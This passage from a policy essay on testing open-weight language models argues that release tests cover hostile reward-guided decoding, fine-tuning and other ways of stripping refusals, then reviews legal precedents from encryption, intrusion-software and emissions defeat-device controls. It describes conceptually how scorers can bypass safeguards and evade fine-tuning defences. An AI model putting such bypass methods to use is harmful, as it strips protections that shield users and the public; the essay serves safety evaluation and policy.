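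Tse and colleagues want safeguards tested against the full range of changes people could make, including fine-tuning, steering, editing, pruning and merging with other models. They don't name reward guidance, so a developer could follow the list literally by testing a few steering vectors and never attaching a scorer, but those tests wouldn't cover the full range. Z.ai helped write the framework, which presents the release of GLM-5.3 as a practical example, so the framework is not independent evidence that the release was safe.

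European rules also support assuming hostile guidance. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice commit to adversarial testing of models with systemic risk, and to safeguards robust enough for the way they release the model. The chapter gives fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking as examples, so it doesn't exclude other attacks.

None of this helps much unless the developer decides which adversary it is testing for. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) finds that developers often leave this unclear. Zhang proposes describing each adversary by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The developer would write the description before running any tests, much as medical researchers register a trial's plan in advance. Otherwise, a developer could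 run a weak attack, see it fail and then decide that this was the attack it had been worried about.

Zhang also warns that tests are better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. In February 2026, after extensive testing, Anthropic said it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Opus 4.6 is a closed model, so Anthropic could still monitor its use after release.

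### Whether a fine-tuning test covers guidance

Exact guidance and perfect retraining produce the same behaviour when they use the same reward, so a developer might hope that one strong fine-tuning test would cover both. Let $D$ be the probability that an altered model completes a dangerous task. An ideal fine-tuner could reproduce whatever an ideal scorer achieves and could also teach the model new material, so

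$$\max_{\text{guidance}} D\;\le\;\max_{\text{fine-tuning}} D$$

The trouble is that a developer never measures the maximum on the right. It measures $\hat D$, the result that one team got with one budget:

$$\hat D_{\text{fine-tuning}}\;\le\;\max_{\text{fine-tuning}} D$$

The best guided result and the measured result are both below the same ceiling, but the mathematics doesn't show which is higher. A successful attack shows only that the worst case is at least that bad, although Tse and colleagues write that simulated tampering gives tighter upper bounds on what people could extract. The attack's result is a good estimate of the worst case only if the testers tried about as hard as a real adversary would.

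Further training of the base model behind GLM-5.2 produced GLM-5.3, which scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench. Anyone who tested GLM-5.2 with a small amount of fine-tuning after its release in June would probably have greatly underestimated what further training could achieve. Few adversaries can match Z.ai's training, but the framework's strongest adversary has resources comparable to the developer's.

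Some defences would make a fine-tuning test especially misleading. Suppose a developer builds in a mechanism that ruins the model when somebody fine-tunes it on harmful material. When testers fine-tune the model, it writes nonsense and completes 3% of the dangerous tasks. With a scorer guiding its decoding, the model might complete 30%, because the scorer doesn't change the weights and so wouldn't trigger the mechanism. These figures are invented, but the study presented at ICML in 2026 found that defences against fine-tuning were brittle against attacks that left the weights unchanged. Casper and colleagues also warn that without common tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that do well in evaluations. A defence designed to pass a well-known fine-tuning test could be superficial in this way.

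People who can't retrain a large model may also be able to use guidance. Cornelißen gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum memory for GLM-5.3. Full fine-tuning normally takes several times as much memory as running a model, but a small scorer can be trained on a desktop computer and attached to a model on a rented machine. This advantage is limited, because somebody else can fine-tune the model once and share the result. It would matter most in the first weeks after a release, before altered copies appear online, and for very large models that few people can retrain.

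An adversary can also combine the methods by fine-tuning a model and then choosing among its replies. For best-of-n, a developer can work out a limit without testing a single scorer, because the method needs at least one successful reply to choose. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability $p$, the limit for $n$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking puzzles. If that is right, best-of-n would need at least that many, even with a perfect scorer. They think this many attempts may be practical for a well-funded group searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter attackers who need to stay unnoticed on a live system.

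The limit doesn't apply to guidance that intervenes during a reply, so token-level guidance needs its own test.

### Ability and durability

A capability test measures the most dangerous help anyone could get from a model. Testers can use whichever method works best, usually fine-tuning, and add guidance as a check. A durability test, which measures how much effort it takes to defeat a safeguard, has to cover each method separately because an adversary will choose the easiest.

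The gpt-oss results show why a developer needs both. The refusals weren't durable at all, but OpenAI still had a reasonable case for releasing the model because the abilities they guarded were below its High level. For a more capable model, the same weak refusals could be a reason not to release it. A developer that relies on safeguards to make a dangerous model safe needs much stronger evidence that they will last.

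Tse and colleagues recommend estimating the "safety gap", the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They cite evidence that the gap widens as models get larger. But the gap alone can be misleading, as three invented models show:

| Model | Dangerous tasks completed as released | With safeguards defeated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 60% | 58 points |
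| B | 58% | 60% | 2 points |
| C | 2% | 4% | 2 points |

Models B and C have the same gap, but B will help almost anyone who asks, while C can't do much harm. Once somebody has defeated A's safeguards, A is as dangerous as B, so A is safer only to the extent that those safeguards are hard to defeat. A developer should therefore publish both scores as well as the gap, and say how much effort it took to get from one score to the other.

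A release test should also separate the loss of refusals from any gain in ability. Wallace and colleagues could do this because they tested one version of gpt-oss that had only lost its refusals and others with extra training. Guidance is most likely to affect refusals, so the fairest comparison for a guided model is the version that had only lost them.

Durability also matters when nobody is trying to defeat a safeguard. The hardware shop just wants short, cheerful replies. A developer could attach a few ordinary commercial scorers, such as ones for brevity, friendliness and sales, and check whether the model still warns about carbon monoxide. This may be the most useful guidance test to run, because far more businesses will use guidance to make an assistant friendly than to make it dangerous.

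### The number of possible scorers, and the cost

Developers can't test every scorer, because people can write any reward they like. They can't test every fine-tuning attack either. Casper and colleagues describe exhaustive testing as computationally prohibitive because even a standard attack can vary in its data, length and settings, and no one yet knows which variations are redundant. Nobody concludes from this that developers should stop testing fine-tuning.

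Also, only some of the possible scorers matter for safety. A hostile deployer will mostly want the model to refuse less, warn less or disclose less. Testers could prepare a few scorers for each aim and use each one at several strengths. One scorer can often guide many models, so a public body such as AISI could keep a private collection and try it on every major release. It would have to replace the scorers from time to time, or developers might learn to defend against them specifically. A model that passed could still fail against an untested scorer, and developers should say so when they report the result.

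Cost is a more serious objection. A university or small company can't spend millions of dollars on a simulated attack, but a basic guidance test would be much cheaper. Testing 400 risky requests with six scorers at three guidance strengths would produce 7,200 replies, or 3.6 million tokens at 500 tokens per reply. At $5 per million tokens, generating them would cost $18. Running the scorers would add to this, and training them could cost more, but testers could reuse them on other models. The largest expense would probably be paying experts to check whether the answers would work.

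*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) sensibly argues that regulators should prefer the less burdensome of two equally effective evaluations. Regulators can do this only if researchers record how well each test works and how much it costs. If a cheap guidance test predicted how refusals would fare under expensive fine-tuning, small developers could use it as a first check. Researchers would have to run both tests on the same models to find out whether it does.

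Tse and colleagues also recommend matching the testing to the model's capability, with the most intensive tests for models that exceed the best closed models, standard tests for those level with them, and simpler tests for those well below. This would spare most small developers the more demanding tests. However, the level of testing should be set separately for each danger, because a model that is mediocre overall might be unusually good at one dangerous task.

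### When similar models are already public

A release adds little risk if an equally capable model is already available, so a developer whose model is behind its rivals might hope to skip the worst-case tests.

How much new capability a release appears to add depends on which models the developer compares it with. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4, about 22 points above the 32.2 of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that CAISI had found to be ahead of GLM-5.2. Two closed models in Z.ai's comparison scored above 76, so GLM-5.3 added nothing new relative to them. The comparison with Kimi K3 is more relevant to misuse, because the companies that run closed models can block requests and ban customers.

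The developer also has to test its own model and its rivals under the same conditions. If it leaves refusals intact in its own model but removes them from a rival, its own model will look safer than it is. The comparison in the gpt-oss study was biased the other way, making the developer's own model look less safe, which is the better error to make before an irreversible decision.

Even fair comparisons can miss a gradual increase in risk. Suppose developers may publish any model that scores no more than three percentage points above the best public one on a test of dangerous ability. If the best public model now scores 20%, the best score could reach 50% after ten releases, even if every developer followed the rule. OpenAI's team recognised this problem and recommended considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk. Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.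 A fixed upper limit would be a stronger protection, because it would stop the increase at, say, 40%, whatever rivals had published. But the first developer to reach the limit would have to withhold its model while slightly weaker ones remained available, and would probably call this unfair.

Marginal risk is also a poor reason to skip a durability test. Even if another company's model is unsafe, a shop still needs to know whether its own assistant will keep warning customers.

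### A test with fixed limits

A release test could include hostile guidance without becoming endless if the developer set limits for each kind of adversary. The four kinds below are from Tse and colleagues' framework, and the limits are only illustrative:

| Adversary | Limits on the test | Ways of changing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | A few hours, using only published tools | Prompts and ready-made scorers |
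| Skilled developer | A few days on one machine | Light fine-tuning, activation steering and simple scorers |
| Professional team | Several weeks on rented machines | Full fine-tuning, token-level guidance and combinations |
| Well-resourced actor | Computing, data and staff comparable to the developer's | All of these, with extra training in dangerous subjects |

The labels leave out some important details. A professional team of programmers may know nothing about biology, for example, so the developer should complete each description using something like Zhang's six attributes, then fix the budgets before testing starts. A professional team can also share an altered model with ordinary users, so a developer can't dismiss a successful attack just because it took a skilled team several weeks.

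For each adversary, the testers would report the most harmful result and the method that produced it. They would give scores for the model as released, with its refusals suppressed, and with extra training in dangerous subjects. They would also check, as Hossain and colleagues did, that the altered model hadn't lost much of its ability. At least one attack should be a kind the developer hadn't used when building its safeguards. Otherwise, the developer might have prepared the model for exactly the attacks in the test.

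The results should affect the release. If ordinary users can defeat the refusals with a ready-made scorer, the developer should ignore the refusals and decide based on the model's abilities alone. If only a well-resourced actor can get dangerous help, the developer might release the model in stages while defenders prepare. The slower tests could run while trusted partners have access, as long as the developer is willing to postpone releasing the weights if the results are bad. A fixed two-week delay might be too short for several weeks of fine-tuning and expert review.

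Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the affected tests after a material change to a model's training data, later training, design, tools or method of release. GLM-5.3 would have needed new tests under this rule even though it shares a base model with GLM-5.2. A new kind of scorer for guiding decoding could be another reason to test again. Hosts and deployers could still learn of a risk from a bad result after the weights are public, and the result could inform the decision about the next model.

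Testers also have to decide how much to publish. Wallace and colleagues described their methods only in outline and didn't release the hostile versions of gpt-oss. Hostile scorers need similar care, and perhaps more, because a scorer made to test one model may also work on the next model. Developers could publish the budgets and scores but share the scorers only with testers they trust.

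## Precedents from controls on publishing and exporting dual-use knowledge

A developer that shares its hostile scorers only with trusted testers does so by choice. Governments have sometimes made this kind of restraint compulsory, usually through export controls, which require a licence to send a listed item or certain knowledge abroad. These controls can work while the owner keeps the material private, but they have done little about material that was already public. Several have also hindered people trying to improve safety.

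### Encryption

Until late 1996, American law treated strong encryption software as a munition. Anyone exporting it needed a State Department licence, and officials generally regarded posting code on the internet as an export. The duty to get a licence fell on whoever published the code, including students.

Companies could usually export only weak versions, often with 40-bit keys. An attacker who tries every such key has about a trillion to get through:

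$$2^{40}\approx1.1\times10^{12}$$

In 1995 a French researcher with about 120 workstations broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit export key in eight days. Each bit added to a key doubles the attacker's work but adds very little to the user's. The 128-bit keys that Americans could use within the United States would have taken $2^{88}$ (about $3\times10^{26}$) times as long to search.

The controls did not keep strong encryption inside the United States. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the email encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and then dropped the case. The rules did not cover printed books, so PGP's supporters published its source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and rebuilt the software from it.

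Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department in 1992 whether he could publish an encryption method he had written. Officials told him he needed a licence, and he sued. A panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for him, two to one, in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* in 1999. The judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, so a licence requirement restrained speech before publication. They objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and that courts could not review their decisions. They also said they were not deciding whether all software is speech.

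Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice left open whether code is speech, though people often cite it as having settled the question. The full appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion and agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption export rules in January 2000, before the court could decide. After that, people could generally publish encryption source code if they told the government where to find it. Since 2021, they haven't had to notify the government if the code uses standard methods.

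Websites and browsers kept supporting the weak export versions of encryption for compatibility, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many of them into using those versions. The controls were meant to keep strong encryption from foreign adversaries, but they also left Americans less secure.

Open weights resemble PGP in that nobody can recall copies once they are released. The resemblance is weaker when it comes to who benefits. Encryption mostly helps the defender, but a language model steered by a scorer that favours harmful output gives its potential victims no such built-in advantage.

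### Whether weights are speech

Bernstein's argument fits the research on guidance well, because a new decoding method usually appears as a paper with some source code, and other researchers read both. The argument fits the weights less well, because people learn little from reading billions of numbers.

Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mainly serve as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) likewise concludes that the First Amendment's protection of speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights.

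An article on the legal site Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that language models are models of human expression and so have a claim to count as "pure speech", which would subject any restriction on them to the strictest review. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, also on Lawfare, takes a third position. It argues that a chatbot's opinion about the best Beatle is hard to treat as a message from one person to another, because it may be an opinion that neither the user nor anyone at the company shares. It accepts, however, that some laws on weights or outputs could still be unconstitutional.

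Rozenshtein's distinction is persuasive for weights, though it produces odd results for guidance:

| What someone publishes | What people do with it | Likely claim to protection |
|---|---|---|
| Paper on a decoding method | Read it | Very strong |
| Source code for the method | Read it and run it | Strong |
| Table of word scores | Read it and run it | Arguable |
| Weights of a reward model | Run them | Weaker and unsettled |
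| Weights of a language model | Run them | Weaker and unsettled |

These entries are predictions, since no court has ruled on most of them. If they are right, a table of word scores that steers a model's tone would have a better claim than a reward model that does the same, because a person can read the table.

Code can be regulated even when it is protected as speech. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was speech but applied a less demanding test because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. On the same reasoning, courts might uphold a narrow rule against distributing scorers built to defeat safeguards, but they would almost certainly strike down a rule against explaining how guidance works.

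Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, suggests responding to the uncertainty by building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme for weights, whether or not the Constitution requires them. Based on the Bernstein panel's objections, these protections could include published criteria, a short deadline for the decision, and prompt review by a judge. A developer would then know what it had to show before release, and the scheme would be more likely to survive a legal challenge.

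### Intrusion software

In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, added tools for breaking into computers to their common list. They were worried about companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. Each country had to write its own rules, and exporters had to apply for licences.

The drafters tried to word the control carefully. They defined intrusion software as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and then to extract or alter data or make a program run instructions supplied from outside. They controlled systems designed to generate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself, which might sit on a victim's computer.

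Security researchers objected that they do the same things as attackers, but with permission. To show that a flaw is serious, a researcher often writes a program that exploits it and sends the program to the manufacturer, which may be in another country. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rules in 2015, it received more than 200 comments, most of them hostile. Google warned that it might need thousands of licences, or even tens of thousands. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the same office can also count as an export, so members of a company's security team might have needed licences to discuss their work with each other.

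The department withdrew the proposal, and the United States renegotiated with the other members. In December 2017 the members excluded from the controls technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. They also narrowed the wording about operating or communicating with intrusion software to "command and control", but tools for generating or delivering such software stayed on the list. American rules based on the revised text took effect in 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

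These controls never covered published software, because Wassenaar's general rules exempt software in the public domain. A company might therefore need a licence to sell an attack tool privately, while a volunteer could post a similar tool publicly online without one.

This is the closest of the older precedents to a hostile scorer, because both involve a separate tool for defeating protections in somebody else's product. It also shows how difficult such a tool is to define. A safety team needs a scorer that rates how harmful replies are, but a deployer can use the same scorer against a model's safeguards by reversing the sign of the guidance strength. Export controls often depend on whether an item was "specially designed" for the controlled purpose, and the safety team's scorer would not meet that test.

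A definition could instead cover any scorer *capable* of weakening safeguards. That would include most reward models, the sales scorer at the hardware shop and possibly a list of polite words. Exceptions for testing and disclosure, like those of 2017, would help researchers, but not the many businesses that use scorers only to control tone or length.

### Pathogen research

In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers about forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. The work could help health agencies recognise such strains in nature, but it might also help someone create a dangerous strain.

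No law clearly covered publication of the papers in the United States. In December 2011 an official advisory board recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments and share them only with people who had a good reason to see them. But nobody had a system for deciding who those people were or for getting the details to them. A meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and supported publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by twelve votes to six for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared within three months.

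The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his paper to an American journal. He applied under protest and received one. A Dutch court later agreed that he had needed it, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without settling the question.

American policy then moved towards reviewing research much earlier. Under a policy that the White House science office published in May 2024, scientists with federal funding have to identify risky experiments when they propose them. Their institution assesses the risks, and the funding agency must approve the most dangerous work before it begins. The policy also encourages, but doesn't require, institutions to review computer models that could help design dangerous pathogens.

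On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy took effect, President Trump signed an order pausing federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen harmful new abilities. The order also gave the science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The deadline passed that September without a new policy, so institutions continued to follow rules the government had already decided to change. It is unclear whether a final replacement has since taken effect.

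The H5N1 case supports review before release, while a funder or developer can still change the plan. Once the two finished papers were with journals, the choice was between publishing them in full and publishing them in part, and nobody knew how to manage partial publication. A developer with a finished open-weight model is in a slightly better position because it can offer hosted access before releasing the weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

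Funding controls don't transfer easily to open-weight models. Relatively few laboratories can do this work on viruses, and many of them rely on public grants. Most developers of open-weight models are private companies, and the leading ones are Chinese. Reward models are even harder to supervise through funding because a small one may take less than an hour to train.

In *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue that export controls on biological knowledge, which are meant to stop the spread of bioweapons, may be increasing the risk. They point out that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI disclosed in mid-2025 that their models often had more biological expertise than human specialists. Testing such a model properly may require a developer to discuss dangerous details with experts of several nationalities, and an export rule that makes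 those conversations risky could make the test worse.

### The American rule on model weights

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the first American export rule aimed at model weights. It created a control-list category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations. Exporters would have needed a licence to send such weights to most countries.

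The Commerce Department exempted published weights from the controls. According to an article on Tech Policy Press, the practical reason is that nobody can contain their distribution once they are published. The department also judged at the time that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks. It exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model too, because there was little point in restricting them when anyone could download a better one. The controls would therefore have covered fewer closed models as open models improved.

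The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying, so the rule was never tested. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as gone, whereas Tech Policy Press describes 4E091 as a category that the department doesn't enforce. Either way, no control on model weights was being enforced when the next dispute began.

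American export regulations generally don't apply to software and technology that is freely available to the public, so a developer can take its weights outside the regulations by posting them publicly.

Congress or the Commerce Department could write an exception, and the department has done so before. Since 2020 its regulations have covered certain files for making the frame or receiver of a gun on a 3D printer or similar machine, even after someone posts them online. That exception is workable because each file produces one recognisable part with one main use. A reward model has no comparable product, because its effect depends on the language model it guides and on the strength and sign of the guidance.

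A compute threshold wouldn't catch it either. Training the shop's eight-billion-parameter scorer, including its starting model, would take less than a hundredth of the compute threshold in the 2025 rule.

### The directive against Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to all foreign nationals, wherever they were. The Next Web calls this the first export control aimed at specific AI models instead of chips. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

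Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company believed the government was reacting to a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known software flaws, which it said other public models could also find. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but said the process should be transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts.

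Three days later, about 100 cybersecurity leaders called on the government to reverse the order. As with the controls on intrusion software, a measure meant to stop attackers had taken a tool away from defenders. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) reports that the government lifted the restrictions after nearly three weeks, when Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. Cody thinks the restrictions were hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere.

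The legal basis was also doubtful. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, an export inside the United States requires the "release" of technology to a foreign person. Fable's users send prompts and get answers, but never see the weights. The department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations and said that potential access to technology isn't a release. The essay also notes that the regulations don't treat sharing finished software with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though people can reconstruct source code from it with enough effort. This weakens an argument the government could make, that a user might copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers.

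Handing over actual weights probably would be a release, according to the essay. Export law therefore fits the technology badly. A government can quickly switch off a hosted model but may lack the authority under export law to do so. Weights fit the definition of an export much better, but the rules stop applying once the developer publishes them. If the department had sent the same letter about an open-weight model that people had been downloading for a month, the developer could have done little more than take down its own page.

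### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports three tests for large models: training with $10^{26}$ operations, at least two trillion parameters, or a global top-ten place in rankings that the draft doesn't identify.

The parameter test matters because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Suppose a developer uses 30 trillion tokens to train a model that has three trillion parameters but uses only 100 billion for each token. By the usual formula, training takes about $1.8\times10^{25}$ operations, well below the compute threshold, but the model easily meets the parameter test. A similarly sized successor to Kimi K3.1 Pro would too.

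The large-model controls would not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, so Chinese companies could keep selling their models as services. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that technology already public through open-source releases would be exempt, and that open-source exports would get simplified licensing. A developer might therefore need permission to publish its next model, even though its earlier open-source models could still circulate freely. The consultation closed on 15 November.

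According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), the draft would also prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities. Defenders also need to discover vulnerabilities, so China may face the same objections as the Wassenaar countries did.

*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, considers what the draft means for AI sovereignty, a country's ability to run AI on its own terms. CNAS sees a potential shift in Beijing's policy. A hospital in a third country that runs a Chinese model on its own machines could keep using its copy, but it would gradually lose out as newer models became available only as services that a foreign company could monitor, change or switch off.

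### The argument over open weights in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the debate in Washington was mostly about Chinese models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that the two companies, otherwise fierce competitors, were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. It adds that companies with closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible if foreign developers had copied American models through distillation.

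More than 200 companies and organisations signed Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, published on 24 July 2026. The signatories accept that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse, but they think prohibition is the wrong response. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and rehearse attacks. They also argue that outside researchers can find flaws in open models that would stay hidden in closed ones, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

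Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in this position. Nvidia sells the chips that open-weight models run on, and others host those models or build products with them. OpenAI and Google signed a few days after publication.

Anthropic didn't sign. In the company's own published position, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says it has never advocated a ban on open weights, and he calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argues that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would also fail to stop the people he worries about, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead proposes keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

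Amodei disagrees with the signatories about who benefits from wide access. In biology, he fears that an attacker with a capable model could quickly make a pandemic virus, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He wants models tested before release to settle such questions, and says the testing would have to be global and include China. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open ones, so it has a commercial interest in this outcome too.

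Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, doubts the company's stated opposition to a ban and accuses it of wanting to ban "everything that makes [open-weight models] good". He sees distillation as learning from another model's answers, not as theft. He also argues that restrictions would lead developers around the world to build on Chinese models instead of American ones, much as earlier programmers built the internet on Linux.

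Others tried to treat bans and safety rules as separate questions. An article on Tech Policy Press agrees that banning open models is a terrible idea, but argues that there is no reason to exempt them from requirements to reduce risk. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) calls on governments to abandon export controls that don't work and to recognise that companies providing access to models are often best placed to act.

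Instead of restricting releases, Hedlin proposes that the American government promise tens of billions of dollars to developers and pay only when their open-weight models meet set standards of performance and safety. The United States could then share its safeguards with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. He also thinks the two governments could agree on limits more easily if both had leading open-weight models. His plan depends on researchers finding safeguards that last after release, which they haven't yet done.

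The signatories and Anthropic are closer than the quarrel suggested, since neither wants a ban. They disagree mainly about when someone has to show that a model is dangerous or safe. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable for the hardware shop, because it can disconnect a bad scorer after the first complaint. It is a poor rule for a model that might help to start a pandemic, because nobody could withdraw the weights by the time the harm had been demonstrated.

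The older cases don't support a general claim that openness favours defenders. Openness did favour them with encryption, because users can encrypt data with little effort and attackers need enormous effort to break it. With intrusion software, openness helps both sides, and which side benefits more depends on whether people install fixes before attackers use the flaws. Amodei's fear about biology is plausible because vaccines take so long to make and distribute. Testing each danger separately, as he suggests, makes more sense than assuming the same answer for all of them.

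### Where controls could still act

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Earlier controls on dual-use knowledge may help identify those chokepoints.

The most obvious time to impose controls is before publication, while the developer still has the only copy. A government could require a licence or a test for the few models above a high threshold. To do this through export law, the United States would first have to write an exception to its rule on published material. The requirement would also bind only developers within the government's reach, so a model published in another country would still be available to everyone.

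Governments could also control advanced chips, which they can count and inspect, and which are needed in large numbers to train a leading model. Chip controls limit who can train such a model, but they hardly affect guidance during decoding, because an adversary with a downloaded model needs only enough computing power to run it and a little more for the scorer.

After publication, the remaining points of control are companies that provide a service. A host can refuse to run a dangerous combination of model and scorer, and a repository can remove a scorer that its author openly offers as a way to defeat safeguards. A company selling hostile scorers to foreign customers would resemble the spyware firms that worried the Wassenaar countries in 2013, and governments could require it to have a licence. None of these measures would stop a person working alone with files they had already downloaded.

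Any such licence rule would need to define which scorers it covers, and a definition based on how scorers work would cover far too many. Looking at what the seller promises and what it knows about its customers would be easier, and some rules on add-on devices already do this.

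## Precedents from rules on modified products and add-on devices

American law regulates add-ons to lawful products, such as car parts that defeat pollution controls and devices that turn pistols into machine guns. Some rules apply to whoever makes or fits the add-on, and others to the seller of a product that is too easy to convert.

These rules were not written with guidance during decoding in mind, but lawmakers could borrow their legal tests. Those tests would give different results for a general reward model (such as one the hardware shop might buy to keep its assistant friendly), a scorer trained only to defeat refusals, and an open-weight model released with safeguards that are easy to bypass.

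### Car parts that defeat emission controls

The US Clean Air Act prohibits knowingly disabling the emission controls on a vehicle in use. It also prohibits making, selling or installing a part if "a principal effect" is to bypass or defeat those controls, and the person knows or should know that customers will use it that way. The law also covers software. DieselNet's *US DOJ will no longer pursue criminal charges* (2026) gives electronic "tuners", which reprogram a vehicle's original software, as a common example of tampering.

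Under this test, the friendliness scorer would normally be lawful because it mainly affects tone. But a part can have more than one principal effect. If customers kept telling the scorer's maker that their assistants had stopped giving safety warnings, the maker could hardly say it had no reason to know about this effect. The hostile scorer would clearly fail the test.

The ban on parts wouldn't apply to the base model, which corresponds to the vehicle. However, if an owner can readily adjust a setting that affects emissions, federal rules for many engines require the manufacturer to make sure the engine meets the standards throughout the range of adjustment. A similar rule for open-weight models would require developers to test them at a range of guidance strengths.

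Makers of lawful parts can protect themselves by testing. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2026) explained in a July letter to SEMA, the parts industry's trade association, that a company can document that a suitable vehicle fitted with its part still passes the tests the carmaker used for certification. Arnold & Porter's *New Presidential Memorandum and EPA Guidance on Vehicle Tampering* (2026) describes a similar policy for repairs, which don't count as tampering if the person has a reasonable basis to conclude that they won't make emissions worse. The firm that makes the friendliness scorer could likewise attach it to a popular open-weight model, rerun the model's safety tests at each recommended strength, and publish the results.

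The Clean Air Act protects controls that carmakers installed to meet federal standards. But no American agency certifies a language model's refusals, and the law rarely requires a model to refuse anything. Lawmakers would have to decide which safety behaviour deserves protection before they could ban scorers that defeat it.

The EPA has concentrated on sellers, because one seller can supply thousands of owners. In 2020 the agency estimated that owners had removed the emission controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickups over about a decade. In fiscal years 2020 to 2023, it concluded about 170 civil cases over defeat devices, with penalties of about $55 million. The government also sued eBay, alleging that it was responsible for the sale of more than 343,000 such devices. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024, relying on the law that protects online services from liability for other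 people's posts. A repository that hosted a hostile scorer could try the same defence.

The federal government has since cut back criminal enforcement sharply. In January 2026 the Justice Department announced it would stop bringing criminal charges for tampering with onboard diagnostic systems, which monitor a vehicle's emission controls. The National Law Review reports that prosecutors then dropped more than a dozen existing cases. An internal memo reportedly ended criminal cases over selling defeat devices too, though Van Ness Feldman's *Important legal and policy developments continue to reshape compliance* notes some confusion about the scope of the change because the memo wasn't public. *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics* (Guillén, 2026) reports that the president pardoned nine people. *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel 'defeat devices' raise pollution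 concern* (Reichley, 2026) reports that public health advocates were alarmed, while people in the industry said truckers and parts makers needed clearer rules.

The ban itself hasn't changed, and SEMA News points out that only Congress can remove it. 12 Volt News' *SEMA Applauds Rescaling of Federal Enforcement for Emissions Tampering* (2026) warns that a future administration may take a different view, because the time limits for bringing cases outlast any one presidency. A ban on hostile scorers could likewise go unenforced for a few years, and scorers published during that time would stay in circulation.

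### Tools that break digital locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, passed in 1998, bans breaking a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. It separately bans making or distributing tools for doing so. A tool is illegal if it meets any one of these conditions:

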